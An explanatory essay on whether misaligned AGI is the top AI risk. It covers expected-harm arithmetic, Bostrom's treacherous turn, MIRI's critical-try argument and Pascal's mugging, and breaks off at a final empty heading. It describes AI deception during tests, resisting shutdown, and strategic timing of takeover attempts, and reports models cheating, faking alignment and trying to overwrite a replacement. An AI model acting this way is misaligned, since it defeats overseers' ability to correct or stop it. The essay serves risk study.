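# Is a misaligned or malignant AGI the most severe AI risk? Low probability, irreversible harm and the limits of correction afterwards

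## The claim and how it ranks risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, sets the bar slightly higher, at "all or almost all" cognitive tasks, and calls such a system hypothetical. Anyone who ranks the risks of AI therefore has to compare a hypothetical system with harms that happen every day, such as fraud, and with disasters that might come from human misuse of AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Some people put AGI at the top of the list even though they expect that it will probably not end in disaster. Their reasoning has three premises:

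1. The probability that a misaligned or malignant AGI causes a catastrophe is low but not negligible.
2. The loss, if it happens, is far larger than the loss from other AI risks.
3. Nothing that anyone does afterwards can correct it.

Therefore a misaligned or malignant AGI ranks first among AI risks.

The argument's premises describe a probability and a loss, but it still needs a rule for turning these into a ranking of risks. The usual rule is to rank risks by expected harm, and much of the disagreement is about whether that rule is right and what the calculation should include.

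### The terms

A misaligned AGI has goals or behaviour that depart from what its developers and users intend, but it need not be hostile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

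This is harmless in a game, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* why it might do serious harm in a more capable system. Staying switched on and gaining control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may come to pursue both, whatever its original goal was. An agent with a strong goal of self-preservation would look for ways to stop people from shutting it down, and in the extreme case the surest way would be to eliminate people. Bengio and colleagues stress that this involves no explicit malice towards humans.

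A malignant AGI acts against people, whether someone built it to or it came to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some reasons why a person might direct an AI system to undermine human control: malice, a belief that humans should have less control, or an emotional attachment to AI systems that makes restricting them look unethical. It treats misalignment as the more common worry. (Nick Bostrom uses "malignant failure" differently, to mean a failed AI project that is itself an existential catastrophe, with or without a hostile AI.) The two kinds of AGI could do equal damage, but their probabilities depend on different things. Someone with a motive and access has to direct an AI against people deliberately, while misalignment can result from ordinary training by people who meant well.

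A misaligned or malignant AGI would do its worst harm through loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as a scenario in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates beyond the control of any person or organisation, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The report's glossary and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead say there is "no clear path to regaining control". The wording matters because control that is "extremely costly" to regain can still be regained. Harm is strictly irreversible only if no later action can undo it, however great the effort, and only the "impossible" part of the first definition clearly meets that standard.

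*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control much more broadly, as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which could be temporary. It also describes a scheme that grades such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A "deviation" is low on both scales, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The argument for ranking AGI first concerns only the strict grade. An incident in which developers stop a misbehaving system is therefore not a small instance of the catastrophe, though it may be evidence about how likely the catastrophe is.

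People can also lose control without any resistance from AI systems, by handing over so many decisions that oversight stops working. Researchers call this passive loss of control, and call it active when systems undermine oversight themselves. Uuk and colleagues study the active kind because it is harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable.

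An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The definition goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Bostrom, which the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry quotes. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that only early extinction should count as catastrophic, since humanity must die out at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Loss of control is distinct from existential catastrophe. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that even if nobody can regain control, the outcome may be a bad and permanent state of the world in which people go on living.

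The third premise is about whether humanity can recover, not about individual deaths, which are irreversible whether a pandemic or an AGI causes them. Survivors of a pandemic can rebuild and prepare better for the next one, but an existential catastrophe leaves either no survivors or survivors who no longer have the power to do so.

### Probability times severity

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Bengio and colleagues ask readers to consider the two separately before combining them. They write that people attend to likely events and tend to dismiss unlikely ones as unrealistic, but that an unlikely but very severe event can be just as worrying.

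Expected harm makes that comparison exact. One lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability *p* of each by its severity *s*, and adds up the products:

expected harm = *p*₁ × *s*₁ + *p*₂ × *s*₂ + …

This is also close to ordinary professional practice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by their impact weighted by likelihood.

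An example shows what the rule does. All the numbers in it are invented, and each risk has only one bad outcome.

| Risk (invented figures) | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | 90% | equal to 1,000 deaths | 900 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 50 million deaths | 1 million |
| AGI catastrophe | 0.5% | 8 billion deaths | 40 million |

The AGI catastrophe is 180 times less likely than the fraud, but its expected harm is more than 40,000 times that of the fraud and 40 times that of the pandemic. The AGI catastrophe and the pandemic have equal expected harm when *p* × 8 billion = 1 million, where *p* is the probability of the AGI catastrophe. This gives *p* = 0.0125%, or one chance in 8,000, and below that probability the pandemic ranks first instead of AGI. Estimates of 0.5% and 0.05% therefore produce the same ranking despite differing tenfold.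 Supporters can fairly call this robust, while sceptics can reasonably reply that a conclusion so insensitive to its least certain input deserves suspicion.

The table's figure of 8 billion deaths already includes the third premise, because it is the toll if nobody manages to stop the AGI. If there is a chance *r* of stopping it in time to save everyone, the expected toll is 0.5% × (1 − *r*) × 8 billion, which falls to the pandemic's 1 million only when *r* reaches 97.5%. On these figures, only a very good chance of correction would change the order. Anyone who counts the whole permanent loss as severity, and then gives AGI extra weight for being irreversible, counts the same thing twice.

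### Three choices that decide the order

The first choice is the time horizon. Shortening it doesn't change the order of the risks if every probability shrinks in the same proportion, but it can if the risks arrive on different schedules. Suppose the invented probabilities cover fifty years. A pandemic is about equally likely in any of those years, so a five-year window holds about a tenth of its probability, or 0.2%, which gives 100,000 expected deaths. If AGI arrives late in the period, very little of its 0.5% falls within the first five years. If its probability in those years is 0.001%, the expected toll is 80,000 and the pandemic ranks first. Saeri and colleagues used a five-year horizon when they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. A survey of that kind can rank AGI lower than a fifty-year assessment would, even if the experts' views of the danger are the same.

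Severity scales are often capped as well. The top level of the five-point scale in the same survey, "catastrophic", begins at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If the example is capped in the same way, so that no outcome counts as worse than 1 million deaths, the pandemic scores 20,000, the AGI catastrophe 5,000 and the fraud still 900. Both disasters reach the cap, so only their probabilities distinguish them, and the far larger loss assumed for AGI no longer affects the result. There are decent reasons for a cap, since experts can hardly grade outcomes that nobody has seen, and a survey needs one scale for both privacy violations and bioweapons. Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries at one level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

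The last choice is whether future generations count. The table counts only people alive today. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, because such a risk threatens the entire future of humanity. Add an invented 100 billion future people who would never live, and count each as one death. The expected harm of the AGI case rises from 40 million to 540 million, and the probability at which it ties with the pandemic falls from one in 8,000 to one in 108,000. (The pandemic leaves humanity's future intact here, which is itself an assumption.)

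In the example, AGI ranks first even when future people aren't counted, so the argument doesn't have to rest on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. The ranking depends on future people only for someone who puts the probability below 0.0125% or thinks the AGI would kill far fewer than everyone.

### What the critics deny

Some critics think the probability is too small to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts who find catastrophic loss of control implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first. A probability of one in a thousand would not change the example's ranking, so to rebut the expected-harm version of the argument, critics need reasons to think the probability is below one in 8,000.

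Others reject the word "low" from the opposite side. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case as six steps, all by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
- There are strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
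- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

All six steps have to hold, so the overall probability is the product of each step's chance, given the steps before it. To use invented figures, a 50% chance at every step gives about 1.6% overall, and an 80% chance gives about 26%. Moderate differences at each step are therefore enough to separate a remote danger from an alarming one. At 26%, AGI would rank high on likelihood too, so its ranking would not depend on a special argument about rare events. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. People who hold such a view accept the conclusion but reject the premise that the probability is low.

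Bengio and colleagues do not fit squarely into either camp because they call the likelihood unknown. They argue that extreme severity and unknown likelihood justify applying the precautionary principle, which says one should evaluate such a risk carefully before taking it. This argument does not require a figure like 0.5%. The evidence gives their position some support. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but they state that this label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. Weak evidence is therefore not a reason to call the probability "low" in the first premise.

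Critics of the severity premise fall into two groups. The first argues that other risks could be as severe as misaligned AGI. The Alignment Forum entry lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction as an existential outcome, and a human regime using obedient AI might bring that about. If so, misaligned AGI is one of several risks at the highest level of severity, and they have to be ranked by probability.

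*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a more basic objection to the category of existential risk itself. Bostrom's typology reserves "existential" for harms that are both global and terminal, so genocide and other mass suffering that humanity survives fall into a lesser class. This is a serious objection to any ranking that sorts by category first. It has less force against rankings by expected harm, which count 50 million deaths the same whatever category they fall in. But if the total includes billions of future people, atrocities that humanity survives count for almost nothing compared with extinction.

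One can also accept all three premises and reject the ranking. Effective Altruism Concepts' *existential risks* page lists two objections. The first is that people owe something special to those now alive, which weakens calculations that include future generations. The second is that the risks are so unlikely and poorly understood that work on them achieves less than work on other problems. This second objection is about where to put additional effort, and a risk can be the most severe without being the best use of money. Uuk and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that regulators should keep investing in better evidence because the consequences may be irreversible, but should not divert resources from risks with stronger evidence behind them.

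Gruetzemacher disputes that nothing can be done after an AGI escapes control. Some losses of control could be reversed only with severe damage, and others could not be reversed at all, but Gruetzemacher argues that enough defences built in advance would move scenarios from the second group to the first. The proposals include cryptographic authorisation built into the hardware of autonomous machines and physical shutdown switches for energy infrastructure that only people can operate. Both rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. The paper offers a framework and does not test it. The damage could also be terrible, since shutting down power grids would itself endanger people on life support. And because the defences have to exist before the AGI escapes, the argument is little reassurance if they have not been built.

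## Bostrom's argument that there is no second attempt

The idea that safeguards have to exist before a machine acts is much older than the debate about AGI. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the checkers programs of the day, which revised their strategy by reviewing earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but that they might not do so until long after the machine had finished its task.

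An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator also has to find out in time that something is wrong. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his limbs. He concluded that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they can't intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

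The warning is conditional, and its stakes vary widely. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before he realizes he should have stopped it. Other owners can learn from his failure. Another example is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could never learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games instead, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points while the country perished. In both examples, the machine acts quickly and follows its instructions literally, but it doesn't try to prevent anyone from stopping it.

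### Trial and error

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* extends the point to every existential risk. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents because these happened many times. With existential risks, Bostrom writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is unworkable.

On a narrow reading this is close to a truism, since nobody can learn from an event that leaves no survivors. It becomes a substantial claim only if people can't learn enough from smaller failures of the same kind to prevent such an event. The paper's short entry on "badly programmed superintelligence" doesn't address whether they can. (A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in practically every field, which is a higher bar than AGI.) At the time, Bostrom ranked superintelligence fourth among the sudden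 ways to go extinct, in a rough order of probability that he offered mainly as a basis for discussion. Above it he put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. The lack of a second chance applies to all of these, so it isn't enough to rank AI first.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives reasons why AI in particular might offer no useful practice runs. The argument has four steps:

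1. An AI that does most of the work of improving itself may become so capable, so quickly, that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world.
2. Until then, an AI whose goals conflict with ours has reason to behave well, because people could still switch it off or change it.
3. Good behaviour in a weak AI therefore does not show that the same AI will behave well once it is strong.
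4. If it is misaligned when it gains the advantage, nobody can stop it, and nobody gets to try again.

The case for the first step rests on a simple equation for how fast a system's intelligence *I* grows:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

*O* is optimisation power, roughly the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, *O* depends on budgets and hiring. Once the AI does most of it, *O* rises with *I*. If *O* equals *I* and *R* is a constant *k*, *I* grows exponentially, following *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level.

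Growth is even faster if improvement gets easier along the way. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose capability doubles every 18 months under steady human effort, because *R* falls as *I* rises. Once the AI contributes as much as all the people working on it, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times more capable. These figures depend on the assumption about *R*, which nobody has measured. Bostrom acknowledges this and does not rule out a slow takeoff.

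Rapid growth gives one project a decisive advantage only if its rivals are far enough behind. For six strategic technologies of the Cold War, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, Bostrom finds that the second superpower succeeded one to 60 months after the first. A takeoff that lasts days or weeks would almost certainly be over before the runner-up's had begun, while one that lasts decades would leave several projects at similar stages. The outcome is less obvious for a takeoff of intermediate length. If the climb from human level to superintelligence takes a year, and growth speeds up after nine months when the AI begins to drive its own progress, a project with a six-month lead finishes while its rival is still three months short of that point.

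Bostrom calls the switch from good behaviour to bad the treacherous turn. It undermines the obvious safety plan, which is to watch an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves. Both a friendly AI and an unfriendly one would behave well there, since both benefit from release. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much this matters. Passing a test multiplies the odds that the system is aligned by

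P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

In an example with invented figures, an aligned system always passes the test. If a misaligned system passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by ten. If the misaligned system recognises the test and passes 99% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.01. Developers would still learn a great deal from a failed test.

The turn can happen even if the AI has never deceived anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, the best method available is to be helpful and make money. Once the AI is clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, it switches to that method because it achieves the same goal better. The AI behaved honestly in every earlier test, but none of the tests predicted this change.

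### Malignant failures

Most AI projects that fail run out of money or produce something useless, and their developers can start again. A malignant failure is an existential catastrophe, so it can happen at most once. Only a project that got most things right could build a system powerful enough to cause one. Bostrom describes three types of malignant failure.

In perverse instantiation, the AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that its programmers never wanted. If the goal is to make people smile, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence would understand what the programmers meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles, and this understanding would give it no reason to adopt a different one.

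Infrastructure profusion is a side effect of pursuing a goal without limit. An AI with the goal of making a million paperclips has a reason to continue after reaching a million, because it can never be completely certain that it has made them. It always gains a little by counting again and by building more machines to check the count. If nothing else in its design penalises this, it continues until it has used up the resources that people need to live.

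Mind crime happens inside the computer, where an AI might simulate human minds in such detail that they are conscious, experiment on them to learn about psychology, and then delete them. It could have more victims than any genocide in history. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book, a reader objects that mind crime doesn't fit Bostrom's own definition, because it leaves real people free to carry on with their lives and could easily happen twice. The reader has a point. Mind crime could be an appalling moral disaster, but it rules out a second attempt only if it comes with one of the other failures or happens on such a scale that it leaves the future mostly without value.

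Perverse instantiation assumes that programmers write down a goal and the machine follows it to the letter, which is no longer how AI is built. Developers now train systems on huge numbers of examples and corrections, and cannot inspect the goals that result. *The Problem*, published online in February 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for over two decades, argues that developers therefore cannot reliably give a superintelligence any particular goal. They would aim at one goal and get an unrelated one, rather than get what they asked for in a form they didn't want. Bostrom's conclusion that there is no second attempt doesn't depend on which of these failures occurs.

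### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave the argument its best-known recent form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish the time before an AI can kill everyone or resist correction from the time after. Researchers do all their work before that point, but the alignment they achieve has to hold afterwards, under conditions they could not test. Yudkowsky had earlier written in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for pessimism, that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

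This version relies less on speed than Bostrom's. Even if AI improves slowly, there may be a first moment at which AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried. Slow progress helps by making the last system before that moment more similar to the first one after it. Carlsmith's (2024) *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* defines the critical try similarly, as the first point, "if there is one", at which AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.

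MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That estimate doesn't follow from the one-try argument alone. Having only one critical try makes failure permanent, but the likelihood of failure depends on how much people can learn beforehand and on whether any system ever reaches the point of no return.

### Would any system get that far ahead?

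If several AI systems of similar strength exist, run by different companies and governments, one that misbehaves has to overcome all the others as well as the people. The result might then be a disaster that the rest of the world survives and studies. Bostrom accepts most of this for a slow takeoff. He also lists forces that hold a leader back, such as rivals who copy its ideas and governments that might tax it, seize it or break it up. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, as well as how hard alignment is and what happens before the first superhuman AI.

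MIRI answers with a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than people, which comes to about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, because chemical reactions would still take as long as they do now. It expects them to avoid much of this delay through careful planning and very small, fast machinery. This expectation is the weakest part of its case, because the 10,000 figure comes from comparing transistors with nerve cells and is little evidence of how much anyone can achieve by thought alone.

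Having many AIs is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. If developers train them all by similar methods, the AIs may share the same faults, and a group of them could hold a decisive advantage that no single member has. Unlike a single system, however, the group would have to cooperate to use that advantage. The objection therefore makes a catastrophe seem less likely but does not rule one out, and it is most persuasive to those who expect progress to be slow and widely shared.

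### Would it have a goal to hide?

The treacherous turn requires an AI that keeps a stable goal for a long time and subordinates everything else to it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, thinks that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of an "alpha male" onto intelligence. He attributes the desire to dominate to natural selection rather than intelligence. This objection misses part of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but an AI doesn't need a desire to dominate in order to seek control, because control helps with almost any goal.

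Some of the group's readers raise a better objection by comparing machines to people, who juggle many goals and usually settle for a solution that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. One reader argues that any sensible machine would do the same, because weighing every fact against a single objective takes far too much computation. Another replies that human minds are messy because evolution made them, and a designed mind need not be. Neither reader offers evidence about real systems. Bostrom also warns in his book that an AI that accepts the first plan with a 95% chance of success might still choose a plan that takes over the world, since that plan meets the standard too.

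MIRI argues that competent systems will have coherent goals. To finish a long and difficult project, a system must return to the same target after every setback, and a system that can do this will treat interference as another setback. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays relentlessly to win without having desires. But Stockfish has one objective because its programmers gave it one, and MIRI complains that current training rewards local behaviour instead of producing a consistent agent with the intended goal. An inconsistent system might drop its long-term plans or reveal them by accident. It might also do serious damage, so incoherence suggests less successful concealment more than it suggests safety.

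### Warnings, and whether the lessons carry over

The most discussed objection is that people will see partial failures first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom a commenter quotes under *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that experiments and failures before that try teach nothing. The first can be true even if the second is false, and Christiano expects to learn a lot from trial and error. Carlsmith adds that developers might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from that.

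Whether they get the chance depends partly on whether a misaligned AI would wait. Suppose an attempt now succeeds with probability *P*₁ and a later one with probability *P*₂, and let *q* be the chance that the AI stays in operation with its goals unchanged until then. If a failed attempt costs it nothing extra, waiting is better only when

*q* × *P*₂ > *P*₁.

With invented values of 10% for *P*₁ and 95% for *P*₂, waiting is the better choice only if *q* is above roughly 10.5%. For an AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it within months, *q* might be lower than that, and the AI would do best to strike early, even though it would probably fail. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* concedes that this could happen, but still thinks an AI that can confidently win is in a very different situation. Bostrom anticipated that an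 AI may not mind being shut down if it expects its successor to have similar goals, since it can leave the attempt to the successor.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warnings will be clear enough to help. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that there have been plenty already. Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems and pretended to be aligned, and a version of OpenAI's o1 tried to overwrite the model due to replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury is the poison. MIRI adds that the first systems to try something dangerous tend to be bad at it, which leads observers to dismiss the danger. These are good reasons to doubt that a warning will make people stop, but weaker reasons to doubt that researchers can learn from one, and the incidents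 with AI agents in 2026 have given them more to study.

The remaining question is whether lessons from weak systems hold for strong ones. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in low-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. But a capable AI, unlike the Moon, might behave differently in a rehearsal. MIRI says that giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, while he knows he is being watched, can't show whether he would abuse real power. An AI with no real chance of taking over is in the same position. Wiener's war machine had a related problem because it could practise only on games, but it had no reason to play them differently from a war.

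This reply is strong against tests that only observe behaviour, for the reason Bayes' rule gives. It is weaker against examining a system's internal workings, or convincing a fairly weak system that it has a real opportunity and observing what it does. MIRI expects such tricks to fail against a superintelligence, which would notice the inconsistencies, but the critics propose to use them earlier, on systems that people can still fool and switch off. Neither side can settle by argument how far the results would carry over to a superintelligence, because that is an empirical question about systems that don't exist yet.

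MIRI concludes that nobody should make the critical try for now. It wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to align it. It says the most urgent step is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and shut that work down on command. Governments would use the switch while AI systems were still too weak to resist, rather than as an emergency response after one had escaped. MIRI hopes that people who reject a ban will still support the switch, since it would also help with smaller accidents.

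## Pascal's mugging and the arithmetic of expected harm

If an AGI catastrophe allows no second attempt, the loss includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom estimated how many people that might be. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. With lives of about a century each, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person alive today. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so lowering existential risk by that tiny amount is worth

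10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million.

This is his most conservative estimate, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included, he gets at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people for certain. (His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, but he states the equivalent of 10²⁰. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, though it does show how easily an error of ten billion times can go unnoticed among numbers this large.)

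The calculation assumes that two good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first could continue a history that has barely begun.

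Bostrom proposes "maxipok" as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. The rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so a follower of maximin would have to plan as if extinction were coming and might as well enjoy the time left. Maxipok avoids this problem by taking probabilities into account. But if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, even a tiny probability can determine which action to choose.

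### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, while the mugger's number has one more arrow and is larger still.

Nobody should believe the mugger, but it is hard to say how unlikely his threat is. One formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. The threat fits in a sentence, so its probability is tiny but nowhere near as small as 1/(3↑↑↑↑3). When someone multiplies that probability by the threatened harm, the result outweighs everything else they care about. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would do this calculation without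 a person's instinct to dismiss the threat. He had no solution, but said he would rather question his understanding of rationality than pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal instead. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected return is

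10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

for the price of one. Pascal hands over his wallet. He can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, as critics of his famous wager on God do, because every number in the deal is finite. He is trapped by his own principles, since he values each extra happy day as much as the last and has no aversion to risk.

An obvious reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Pascal gives odds of one in 1,000 that he will see 100 livres, and much lower odds for 20,000. If his confidence in a promise of *N* happy days never exceeds *c*/*N*, for some constant *c*, the expected return can't exceed *c* however much the mugger offers. This would solve the puzzle, but Pascal needs a reason for his confidence to fall that quickly, and the version of Occam's razor above doesn't provide one.

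Readers of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the mugger might be just as likely to kill the people if he is paid, so that the two possibilities cancel out. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, even a very slight imbalance between the two probabilities decides whether to pay. Someone else pointed out that anyone who pays can be exploited by every stranger who names a big number. That's a good reason not to pay, but it doesn't identify the mistake in the calculation.

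### What each way out costs

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem isn't limited to muggers. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

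Anyone who judges such prospects must therefore do one of these things:

- refuse one of the trades, however much bigger the next prize is (Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity);
- accept that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good (recklessness);
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

The last of these is of little use to someone who wants to rank risks, because it gives up the consistency that a ranking needs. The usual responses to the mugger are versions of the other two.

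One response to Pascal's mugging is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat them as zero, whatever is at stake. Pascal can then refuse the mugger, but the result depends on how finely he divides up the possibilities. A 50% chance of ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, and someone who ignored each one would ignore the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. Their rule still has a threshold, though, so creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it comes out no better than creating a single good life with a probability just above it. The rule also permits long shots that only just clear the threshold, and these are hardly more sensible than the ones it forbids.

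Another response is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Pascal might say that a quadrillion happy days are almost as good as any number of happy days could be. This limit makes him extremely cautious when pursuing good outcomes. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years come very close to the limit. Offered a coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and an hour of misery, he would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years if losing then meant one more second of misery. The limit also makes his choices depend on events he can't affect. If many wonderful lives in remote galaxies have already brought the total near the limit, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value.

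Limits look even worse when applied to harm, which a ranking of risks has to measure. Beckstead and Thomas point out that extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up. Someone who caps the badness of suffering must at some point accept vastly more suffering in exchange for a very slightly lower chance of it. The one-million-death category in the survey by Saeri and colleagues is a rough practical cap of this kind. It is a sensible way to collect opinions, but few people would defend it as a view of how bad 8 billion deaths would be.

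The remaining response is to accept the conclusion. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that every way of avoiding it is worse. On this argument, people who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their judgements also depend on remote events, such as the quality of life in ancient Egypt. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2023) defends this last argument against later critics.

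Recklessness also has serious problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can give, and a winner should always want to swap the prize for another go. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory has a problem like this, whether or not it uses expected values. On very weak further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.

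This last implication is awkward for anyone who hopes to use recklessness to rank AGI first. If arbitrarily small probabilities count in full, the top risk is whichever one might involve an infinite loss, and a finite catastrophe that kills everyone ranks below it. A defender of the ranking would do better to avoid relying on probabilities like the mugger's. Some philosophers look for a middle position. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should prefer permissivism, on which some of these gambles are neither better nor worse than the safe option.

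### Why 1% is a different case

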